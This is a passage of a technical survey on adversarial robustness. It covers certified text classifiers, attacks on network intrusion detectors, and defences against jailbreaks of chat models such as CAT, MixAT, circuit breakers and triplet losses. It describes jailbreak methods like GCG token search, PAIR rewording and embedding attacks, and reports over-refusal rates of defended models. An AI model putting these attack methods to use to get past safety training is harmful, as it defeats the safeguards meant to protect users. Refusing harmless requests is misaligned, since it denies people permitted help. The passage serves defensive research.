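The proof misses this because it accounts for the size of the inserted vector but not for the shift of the letters after it. Deleting the letter has the same effect in reverse. The experiments used filters spanning 5 or 10 characters, and the certified accuracy at one edit never exceeded the exact figure, so this example does not prove any published certificate wrong. But the certificates for insertions and deletions rest on a proof with a gap, and nobody has checked them exhaustively at two edits.

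### Certificates from random deletion

*CERT-ED* (2024) obtains its certificate by random deletion rather than by limiting the network. It classifies many copies of the text, each with random parts deleted, and combines the answers. The certificate applies to the combined answer, and the classifier can have any architecture.

Suppose each character in each copy of the input has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker substitutes one character, 90% of the copies lose it and look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the substitution can change the average result by at most 10 percentage points. The same limit applies if the attacker inserts or deletes a character, even though this shifts the characters after it. Two edits both disappear from 81% of the copies, so together they can change the average by at most 19 points.

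If the correct class gets 65% of the answers, one edit can reduce its share to 55%, which is still a majority. Two edits could reduce it to 46%, so the certificate covers only one. Even if the answers are unanimous, the certificate cannot cover more than six edits at this deletion rate, because seven could affect more than half of the copies.

The method can only estimate the shares from a sample, so its certificate holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared LipsLev with RS-Del, a random-deletion method from 2023, using 5,000 copies of each text and 95% confidence. They ran RS-Del on the networks they had trained for LipsLev. The results in the table use the same way of measuring vectors for both datasets.

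| Dataset | Method | Clean | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | LipsLev | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| AG News | Random deletion | 48.20% | 4.60% | 0.90% |
| SST-2 | LipsLev | 69.95% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| SST-2 | Random deletion | 59.17% | 22.40% | 4.86% |

Random deletion did much worse on AG News and better on SST-2. But deleting 90% of a 200-character news item leaves about 20 scattered characters, and these networks had been trained on complete texts. Training them on shortened texts would test the approach more fairly. The SST-2 result is also less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the more common label would score 55.7%.

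### One attack type, and hard to tune?

Chai and colleagues object that regularisers tend to be tied to one type of attack and hard to tune. Both criticisms apply fairly well to the growth bound penalty. Its formula contains no attack or synonym list, but Bouri and Saoud state that it suits word swaps that preserve text length, and they tested only those. They also found that the best balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on β, which needs tuning for each model and dataset.

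PuRe is a partial counterexample. It has no loss weight to set, and it improved accuracy under both word swaps and TextBugger, which mixes character and word edits. But the best number of directions to remove depends on the model. Removing one worked best for BERT, while removing three gave a better compromise for Qwen2.5.

A certificate based on edit distance is meant to cover every attack within its limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it guarantees nothing beyond that limit. Replacing "good" with "excellent" takes nine character edits, so a certificate for two edits does not cover this harmless swap. Adversarial training has a similar restriction, since training on word swaps made a model slightly more vulnerable to Charmer's character edits.

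LipsLev also provides the clearest evidence that tuning is difficult. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried adding G to the loss as a penalty instead of fixing it through the architecture. The table shows their SST-2 results for one way of measuring vectors.

| Weight of the penalty | Clean | Certified, one edit | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 2,850 |
| 0.001 | 80.8% | 0.0% | 65.0 |
| 0.01 | 60.1% | 1.7% | 1.4 |
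| 0.1 | 56.2% | 55.7% | 0.0 |
| Limit built into the layers | 62.8% | 7.3% | 1.0 |

With a small weight on the penalty, the network classified well, but none of its predictions could be certified. With the largest weight, it gave almost every text the same answer, so its predictions were robust only because they barely depended on the text. No weight matched the version with the limit built in. That version has no penalty to tune, but its clean accuracy on AG News still ranged from 65.23% to 74.80% depending on how vectors were measured.

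## Network-flow features in intrusion detection

An attacker who edits text can write almost any string of characters, but a network intrusion detector takes numbers and categories that describe traffic as input, and many combinations of these are impossible.

### What a flow record holds

A flow is the series of packets that two computers exchange over one connection. Most detectors read a short summary of each flow instead of the packets themselves. Some of its features are categories, such as the protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) and the service (email or file transfer, for example). Others are whole-number counts, such as the packets and bytes sent in each direction. The rest are quantities computed from other measurements, such as mean packet size or bytes per second.

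A flow has exactly one protocol, which restricts the possible services. Counts must be whole numbers, and computed quantities must be consistent with the values used to calculate them.

Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its mean packet size is 500 bytes. PGD treats each feature as independent, so it might raise the byte count to 5,200 and lower the mean to 480. Each change is only 4%, but no flow can have these values, because 5,200 bytes in 10 packets give a mean of 520.

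Recomputing the mean makes the record consistent but can make the attack fail. Suppose the loss rises by 0.002 for each extra byte and falls by 0.03 for each byte added to the mean. On a linear estimate, an impossible record that adds 200 bytes but lowers the mean to 480 raises the loss by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. With the correct mean of 520, the change is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the detector does better than before the attack. An attacker who takes the rule into account would remove 200 bytes instead. This lowers the mean to 480 and raises the loss by 0.2, a fifth of the impossible record's apparent increase.

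Some attacks enforce the rules that relate features at every step. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, describe one called FENCE, which attacks botnet detectors. It changes the feature with the largest gradient, then updates every related feature to match.

### Features the sender controls

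A sender can pad packets, send more of them or pause between them, but cannot directly set what the other computer sends back. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) groups features by how much control the sender has over them. Features such as the sender's own packet and byte counts are directly controllable. Statistics over many flows are indirectly controllable, because a sender can shift them by repeating the same behaviour. The remote computer or the network determines the uncontrollable features.

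Li tested three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, that read flow features as text and sort the traffic into five classes. The attack made 20 random changes to the controllable features of each flow, recomputed the features that depend on them, and kept the version for which the model gave the true class the lowest score. The results below are for RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The middle row covers only one of the models.

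| Features the model reads | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4–99.6% | 5–12% |
| Without the controllable features | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| Also without features computed from them | 85.7–92.2% | 85.7–92.2% |

Removing the features listed as controllable by the sender lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 14 points, and none of the 180 attack attempts changed the models' inputs. This is true almost by definition, since the attack only changes features that these models do not use. The protection therefore depends on the list being complete, but the five remaining features include the flow's duration, which a sender can extend by pausing, and the number of returned packets, which depends partly on what the sender requests.

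Random changes can greatly reduce accuracy even without a search. In another of Li's tests, one model classified only 15% of RT-IoT2022 flows correctly after a single random change to each flow. On the HIKARI-2021 dataset, the figure was 92%. Random noise does little harm to image classifiers, whose inputs have hundreds of pixels or more, but these models use only about 20 features, so each one may matter far more.

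Li's rules make a record consistent with itself, but they do not prove that some sequence of packets would produce it.

### How often standard attacks break the rules

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on a small neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a widely used set of connection records. Up to 80.3% of an attack's adversarial examples were invalid. FGSM and PGD were poorly suited because they change every feature. C&W, which looks for the smallest successful change, had the lowest share of invalid examples. JSMA, which changes only a few features, was the most practical attack.

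The researchers then filtered the examples and tried them on other classifiers. The table shows what they call severity, where higher values mean a more damaging attack. Each pair of figures gives the severity before and after filtering.

| Classifier | PGD | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 48.03 → 4.27 | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 |
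| Convolutional network | 54.38 → 0.16 | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 |

PGD became almost harmless, while C&W kept most of its effect on the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier. Grini and colleagues conclude that tests with invalid examples greatly overstate how vulnerable detectors are in practice.

That holds for these examples, but it doesn't show that detectors are safe. The filter discards the output of attacks that ignored the rules. A real attacker would search among valid records from the start. Li's attack did that, at least for the rules it covered, and cut accuracy from over 99% to 12% or less. The two studies used different data and models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but rules alone evidently do not protect a detector.

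The size of the fall in severity is also hard to interpret. The paper gives no formula for severity, and if discarded examples count as failed attacks, part of the fall comes simply from discarding them. The filter also rounds binary features back to 0 or 1, which undoes some of the attack.

The share of invalid examples could be higher than reported, because the published filter checks protocols, services, connection flags and yes-or-no features, but not totals or means. The record with 5,200 bytes in 10 packets and a mean of 480 would pass.

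When Grini and colleagues attacked a convolutional network directly, four of the attacks produced no valid examples. These attacks therefore did not test the network against valid records, although the researchers take the result as a sign of robustness.

### Layer-wise adaptive regularisation

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, extended adversarial training with a method called LARAR. It measures how strongly an attack disturbs each layer of the network and adds a penalty for the disturbance. If *h* is a layer's output, *x* a record and *x′* its attacked version, the layer's vulnerability score is the average over a batch of

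$$\text{LVS} = \frac{\|h(x') - h(x)\|_2}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

A layer whose output has length 10 and moves by 1.5 under attack scores 0.15. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FS}} + 0.3\sum_l w_l\,\text{LVS}_l$$

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | Correct answers on clean and attacked records |
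| Auxiliary (aux) | Correct answers from a small classifier attached to each hidden layer |
| Gradient alignment (GA) | Similar input gradients for a record and its attacked version |
| Feature smoothing (FS) | Similar outputs from the last hidden layer for both versions |
| Layer scores | Small disturbances in each layer, with a learned weight *w* per layer |

The network had two hidden layers and classified 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15 as attacks or normal traffic. Hassanin and colleagues tested their margin-and-contrast loss on the same dataset. The comparison included a plain network and one with adversarial training but no layer scores. The transfer column shows accuracy on adversarial examples made against a different model.

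| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Adversarial training | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

LARAR scored 4.2 to 4.5 points higher than adversarial training under attack without losing clean accuracy, but it took 3.3 minutes per epoch instead of 2.8. All three models still did worse under attack than random guessing, which would score about 50% because the task has only two possible answers.

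The PGD attack was also weak. Each feature could move by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but PGD started at a random point in that range and took ten steps of only 0.01. If the gradient keeps its direction, the average feature ends up about 0.09 standard deviations in the harmful direction, compared with 0.3 for FGSM, and a third of the features are still shifted in the opposite direction. This probably explains why PGD did less damage than FGSM to both adversarially trained models. LARAR trained on PGD with the same settings, so a stronger attack might change both its training and its results.

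A more basic problem is that training adjusts the layer weights to reduce the loss. Vulnerability scores are never negative, so the easiest way to do this is to keep lowering the weights. They started at 1 and ended at −19.29 and −19.12. Once a weight is negative, a larger disturbance lowers the loss, so the penalty rewards vulnerability.

The weights probably turned negative early in training. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, here 0.001, at each step while the gradient keeps the same sign. One epoch had about 1,030 batches, so the weights would have reached zero near the end of the first of 20 epochs. The same calculation gives a final value of about −19.6, close to the reported values. The weights therefore mostly reflect the number of training steps and contain little information about which layer is more vulnerable.

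The vulnerability scores still fell during training, by 20% in one layer and 34% in the other. Other terms, such as feature smoothing, must have outweighed the reward. Nasir and colleagues nevertheless credit the adaptive weights with the largest single improvement, from about 28.7% to 30.87%. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so that gain of about two points may be partly chance.

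They also propose using the vulnerability score to flag attacks on a deployed detector. However, the score is computed by comparing a record with its unaltered version, and a deployed detector receives only one version.

The attacks could change every feature separately, including categories coded as numbers, without following the rules of network traffic. Nasir and colleagues argue that the limit on each feature keeps the traffic meaningful, but two small changes can contradict each other, as in the example with 5,200 bytes. Their results therefore measure robustness to changes in a table of numbers. Nasir and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

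### Training on impossible records

Impossible records might still be useful for training if they make a model more resistant to possible ones, and they are much faster to generate. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.12 seconds to make an adversarial example of botnet traffic, and FENCE took 0.95 seconds. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, an attack that alters a Windows program without changing its harmful behaviour, took 45.3 seconds.

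The researchers trained models on unrealistic examples and tested them against realistic attacks. For botnets, the training examples came from PGD, and none satisfied the constraints of network traffic. For text, they came from DeepWordBug, which produces real text, but with misspellings that a spelling checker can easily spot. The realistic attack for botnets was FENCE. For text, it was TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

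| Data | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, Neris | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| AG News | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Training on impossible records gave complete protection in the botnet tests. In the text tests, training on misspellings gave much less protection than training on synonym swaps. It still gave less when run for up to 20 epochs instead of five, with new misspellings in each epoch. For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues report that unrealistic examples had limited to no benefit.

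They explain the differences by comparing the changes each pair of attacks makes. In the malware tests, the realistic and unrealistic changes pointed in different directions, and the unrealistic ones were much smaller. In the botnet tests, the two kinds of change pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.88 to 0.97. But the similarities in the text tests were 0.89 and 0.92, so direction alone can't explain why botnet detectors gained so much more than text classifiers.

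The variety of the realistic examples may matter more. TextFooler's examples were spread widely through the model's representations, and many lay in areas that the misspellings never reached. FENCE changed only a small set of features in most flows. The feature it changed most was also the one PGD changed most, so PGD training covered the weakness that FENCE exploited.

The perfect scores need some caution. FENCE depends on gradients, so gradient masking could have stopped it, and a gradient-free search would be a useful check. Neris is also the only convincing case among the three botnets. The Rbot detector was poor even on clean data, with a 63.5% chance of ranking a random botnet flow as more suspicious than a random harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

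Training on realistic examples reduced performance on clean traffic more than training with PGD did. On Virut, the same measure fell from 80.0% to 71.9% after training with FENCE and to 78.8% after training with PGD.

Later results are also mixed. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) tested ten defences against nine attacks on four intrusion datasets. One of the attacks, CaFA, aims to produce only records that real traffic could generate. The best single defence was adversarial training with PGD on UNSW-NB15, and a variant called TRADES on WUSTL-IIoT, which contains industrial traffic. The next table compares each of these with no defence. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally.

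| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Ordinary | 90.70 | 30.78 | 28.71 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Adversarial | 88.65 | 74.06 | 87.66 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | Ordinary | 94.24 | 28.89 | 3.07 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | Adversarial | 94.81 | 67.17 | 20.85 |

On UNSW-NB15, adversarial training removed nearly all the damage from CaFA and lowered the score on clean traffic by about two points. On WUSTL-IIoT, it helped a good deal against PGD, but the score under CaFA remained very low. Robustness to unrestricted changes therefore does not reliably predict robustness to more realistic ones.

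The attacks in this comparison did not adapt to the defences. Chen and colleagues made one set of altered records for each attack and strength, then tested every defence on the same sets. This may be why training with random noise was the best single defence on the other two datasets, even though it gave little protection to Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers.

The researchers' own method, SAGE, chooses a defence for each record. It raised the average score under attack on UNSW-NB15 from 76.23 to 85.03. However, an attacker who knew how SAGE chooses could try to make it choose a weak defence.

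### Differences between architectures

The type of model can matter as much as its training. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three undefended models on over 1.2 million flows from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of harmless traffic and 11 kinds of attack. The paper calls one model a convolutional network, but it consists of six fully connected layers. The limits below are in standard deviations.

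| Attack and limit | Fully connected network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate model on clean traffic, but its accuracy fell sharply under the smallest attack. A forest has no gradients for an attack to follow, so the researchers used adversarial examples made against the fully connected network. An attack designed for the forest might lower its accuracy even further.

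Raj and colleagues blame the trees' sharp thresholds, because a tiny change can push a feature across one. The choice of features may also have contributed. The models received each flow's timestamp and an identifier, which in a laboratory dataset can reveal which attack was running at the time. A forest could reach 99.98% by memorising these values, and would then fail as soon as they shifted slightly.

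Under FGSM with a limit of 0.01, the forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 score of 0.116. These scores are also very close to the 26.9% and 0.114 that a model would get by labelling every flow harmless.

Grini and colleagues' results also suggest that forests are more fragile. After they filtered out invalid examples, the remaining C&W examples had a severity of 31.39 against the random forest and 1.92 against the convolutional network. Raj and colleagues did not check validity and acknowledge that their attacks produce broken packets. They recommend the fully connected network for practical use, but its advantage over the LSTM disappeared at the largest limit. They tested no defences.

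### Contrastive losses on traffic data

None of these studies tested a contrastive loss against attacks that follow the traffic rules. None of Chen and colleagues' ten defences uses a contrastive loss. LARAR's feature smoothing pulls a record and its attacked version together, but it uses no negative examples, and the attacked versions break the rules. Hassanin and colleagues tested a contrastive loss on traffic, but their attacks, like LARAR's, could change every feature separately.

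As with hyphens in domain names, a contrastive loss based only on labels could make a detector rely more on features that a sender can easily change, such as the packet count. Training the detector to give each flow and a valid altered copy similar representations could counteract this. For example, a malicious flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes might have a copy with 10 extra packets of 100 bytes each, giving 20 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 300 bytes per packet. This training might also lower clean accuracy by less than the 7 to 14 points that Li's models lost when they used no features that a sender can easily change.

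## Prompts to large language models

A chat model such as Llama 3 receives its prompt as a sequence of discrete tokens. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Much as with text classifiers, defenders can train the model on real altered prompts, train it on perturbed embeddings, or change its representations directly.

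Defending a chat model differs from defending a classifier in two ways. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble the original request, as long as the attacker is still requesting the same thing, so a limit on edit distance is of little use. A chat model can also become safe by refusing everything, so refusals of harmless requests count against a defence, much as a loss of clean accuracy does for a classifier.

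Attack success rate here means the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge, usually another language model, rates as harmful. It includes requests the model would have answered without any attack.

### The cost of searching for tokens

An attack called GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changes those tokens to make a harmful reply more likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string has 639,980 possible single-token substitutions. Like HotFlip, GCG uses the gradient to narrow these down, but it then runs the model on the candidates it selects to measure their actual effect. A typical attack tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, which takes about 256,000 forward passes through a model with billions of parameters.

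R2D2, a defence from early 2024, trains on GCG strings but takes only five search steps for each example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate that even these five steps need 2,570 passes through the model, almost all of them to test candidates. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so CAT uses 20 passes, about 129 times fewer than R2D2.

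In total, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes for training and CAT 234,000. The difference is about 700-fold because R2D2 also made more updates (2,000 instead of 780) and attacked more requests in each (32 instead of 8). Needing less computation is still the main argument for CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also justifies CAT this way, because strong jailbreak prompts take a lot of computation to find, while PGD on embeddings is fast.

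### Training on perturbed embeddings

CAT's attack has a specific target. Instead of making the correct answer less likely, it looks for a small shift δ of the prompt's embeddings that makes a particular harmful reply ŷ more likely. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_s \mid x+\delta) + \log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term raises the probability of a safe reply *y_s*, which here is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second makes the harmful reply less likely, and the third preserves good answers *y_u* to ordinary prompts *x_u*. The logarithm in the second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it while the model got worse at everything else. In early trials, models with an extreme value for this term generally stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made the first two terms almost flat beyond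 a set point.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has moved the log-odds of the safe reply over the harmful one, compared with the original model. If *h* is that shift, the loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when the shift is exactly 2. A larger shift raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

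CAT lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, from 70% to 5%, and CAPO lowered it to 17.5%. The same fine-tuning without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations account for nearly all of the reduction. A single gradient step worked at least as well as ten against GCG, although it reduced general ability slightly more. Yang and colleagues had also found that one step was enough for BERT.

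Embedding noise gave much less protection against misspellings in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that GCG and CAT's attack both try to maximise the probability of a chosen harmful reply. Across several Gemma models, the losses under the embedding attack and under GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

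Attacks that reword the request are less similar to the training attack. In one such attack, PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. CAT reduced PAIR's success rate against Mistral-7B only from 90% to 77.5%.

### Refusing "Tell me a story"

R2D2's published model, based on Mistral-7B, refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and it had learned to refuse commands. To measure this, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them, while Zephyr-7B, a related model trained on perturbed embeddings, answered almost all.

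Ordinary ability tests can miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A model may therefore score well on them even if it refuses most requests in a conversation. When the researchers put 5,700 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, into the chat format, R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. On this measure, CAT's advantage over R2D2 was much smaller.

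### Perturbing paraphrases

*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with real altered prompts. A language model first rewords each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. PGD then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so training covers the points

$$x' + \delta, \quad x' \in R(x), \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where R(x) is the set of rewordings. By default, half the batches use reworded requests and half use the original ones, all with perturbed embeddings. The discrete part supplies large changes of wording, and the continuous part explores the area around them cheaply.

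A simpler version, DualAT, alternates between batches of unperturbed rewordings and batches of perturbed originals, much like the joint training of domain-name classifiers. The table compares these methods on Zephyr-7B, using 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer in at least one of seven tests, including one that simply asks. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers to open-ended requests. The last column is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, out of 250 from XSTest, a set designed to expose excessive refusal.

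| Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 61.4 | 1.2% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 50.2 | 66.4% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 55.5 | 49.2% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 54.1 | 6.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 54.2 | 52.8% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 54.3 | 26.0% |
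| MixAT with some GCG strings | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 54.6 | 43.6% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected models well against GCG but poorly against rewording, and training on rewordings had the opposite effect. Combining the two removed most of both weaknesses. MixAT leads DualAT by only three requests in the table, but it was also more robust in eight of the nine mixtures tested.

The training attacks have to be updated as the model changes. Making them all in advance, against the original model, raised the any-attack rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. MixAT nevertheless cost less to train than CAT, about $11 compared with $20 on the same graphics cards, because it needed fewer updates. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training mix raised the cost to about $80.

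The refusal figures are less stable than the robustness figures. In three training runs with different random seeds, MixAT's any-attack rate was 12.5% every time, while the share of harmless requests refused was 12%, 26% and 37%. Attack success can also vary between runs against the same model. PAIR succeeded against one CAT model 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time in three runs, so small differences between moderately robust models mean little.

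Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits, which saves memory, also made them look more robust. Without rounding in training or testing, the any-attack rate was 22.5% for MixAT and 90% for CAT. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, MixAT lowered the rate from 100% to 7.5%, but the model then refused 53% of the harmless requests.

### Circuit breakers

Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, therefore change how the model represents harmful replies, and run no attack during training. They keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. If *h* is a text's representation in the original model and *h′* its representation in the new one, the losses for harmful and ordinary texts are

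$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, \cos(h, h')), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \|h - h'\|_2$$

If a harmful text has the representation (3, 4) in the original model and (4, 3) in the new one, the cosine between them is 24/25, or 0.96. Training turns the new vector until it is perpendicular to the old one, for example at (4, −3), where the loss is zero. The model then tends to produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Ordinary texts and, for Llama 3, examples of correct refusals have to keep their original representations.

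This is a simple contrastive loss in which each pair is the same text in the old and new models. It pulls the pair together if the text is ordinary and pushes it apart if the text is harmful. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one graphics card.

Circuit breakers lowered the average success rate over ten tests, nine of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. R2D2 averaged 31.7%, but against GCG, the attack used to train it, its rate was 7.8%, compared with 11.2% for Mistral with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers hardly changed MT-Bench scores. On 500 harmless requests from real users, they raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3, while R2D2 refused 10.6%.

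Most of the protection from circuit breakers may not require changing the model's representations. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect harmful representations and stop the reply. On Llama 3, with both defences at a refusal rate of 6.2%, the average attack success rate over five tests was 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. But the attacks did not try to evade the classifier, so an adaptive attack might succeed much more often against it.

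Zou and colleagues reported that an attacker who optimises embeddings directly had a 9.6% success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) raised the success rate against circuit-breaker models to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack. Schwinn also co-authored the paper on CAT, a rival defence.

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran the embedding attack with six settings and kept the most harmful answer. The attack succeeded 90.2% of the time according to the HarmBench judge, but only 29.3% according to StrongREJECT. The researchers attribute such gaps to HarmBench tending to score a reply by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers often produce this kind of reply, so the HarmBench figure probably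 overstates the harm. An embedding attack also needs direct access to the model.

### The triplet loss

A triplet loss compares an anchor *a* with one positive *p* and one negative *n*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0, d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m)$$

It reaches zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin *m*. Simko and colleagues use two such losses, one for ordinary texts (*b*, for benign) and one for harmful texts (*h*):

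$$\mathcal{L}_b = \max(0, d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \bar{h}') + m_b)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \max(0, d(h'_h, \bar{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h)$$

As before, a prime marks the new model. The average of the new harmful representations in the batch is h̄′. (One formula in the paper puts a harmful representation in the second distance of the ordinary loss, which looks like a misprint because the published algorithm uses the ordinary one.)

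| New representation of | Pulled towards | Pushed away from |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary text | Its original representation | The average of the new harmful ones |
| A harmful text | The average of the new harmful ones | Its original representation |

Suppose an ordinary text has moved 0.2 from its original representation and lies 0.5 from the harmful average. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2. It falls to zero if the distance from the harmful average grows to 0.7, and stays at zero beyond that. RepBend, an earlier method without a margin, can keep increasing its distances indefinitely, which makes it hard to train. The complete triplet loss also includes a term that keeps the new model's token probabilities on ordinary texts close to the original ones.

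The loss used by Simko and colleagues has two parts that circuit breakers lack. The first pulls harmful texts together, and the second pushes ordinary texts away from them. When both were removed, the results were similar to those of circuit breakers. Restoring the first part consistently improved robustness. Restoring the second as well helped against altered prompts but made the model less robust to embedding attacks. The benefit of separating the two classes, the most typical part of a contrastive method, was therefore less clear than the benefit of clustering harmful texts.

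### Attacks inside the contrastive method

If a model already refuses plain harmful requests, those requests may not produce the representations that lead to a harmful answer. Training on them would then teach the model little about successful jailbreaks. Simko and colleagues therefore use adversarial hard negative mining to find harmful representations that are easy to confuse with ordinary ones.

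The researchers insert a small neural network between two randomly chosen neighbouring layers and train it to make the model produce harmful replies. The resulting representations serve as the harmful examples in the triplet loss. As the defended model changes, they retrain this attacking network. This version combines adversarial training with contrastive regularisation and applies the perturbation to a hidden layer instead of the embeddings.

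The version without this step runs no attack during training, but its harmful data includes existing jailbreak prompts. It therefore learns from a fixed set of attacked texts, as SemRoDe did with film reviews.

The next table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger form of GCG.

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (StrongREJECT) |
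|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 0.0% | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with mined negatives | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Both triplet models were more robust than circuit breakers, but the benefit of mining negatives is uncertain. With mining, the number of successful embedding attacks out of 41 fell from five to two when judged by StrongREJECT but rose from 27 to 31 when judged by HarmBench. REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on three of 80 requests with mining and on none without it. The paper's summary lists reductions from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE-GCG. The first result is for the model with mined negatives and the second is for the model without them, and the two come from different judges.

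Mining takes much more computation than circuit breakers and can take up to 12 hours on a single graphics card. The triplet models trained from Mistral-7B were more vulnerable than those trained from Llama 3, but they did better than circuit breakers.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

All four defences were tested on the same Llama 3 model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the values before and after the defence.

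| Tested by | Defence | GCG success | MMLU score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Circuit breakers | 44.5 → 2.5% | 65.6 → 65.0 | 2.2 → 6.2% (real users) |
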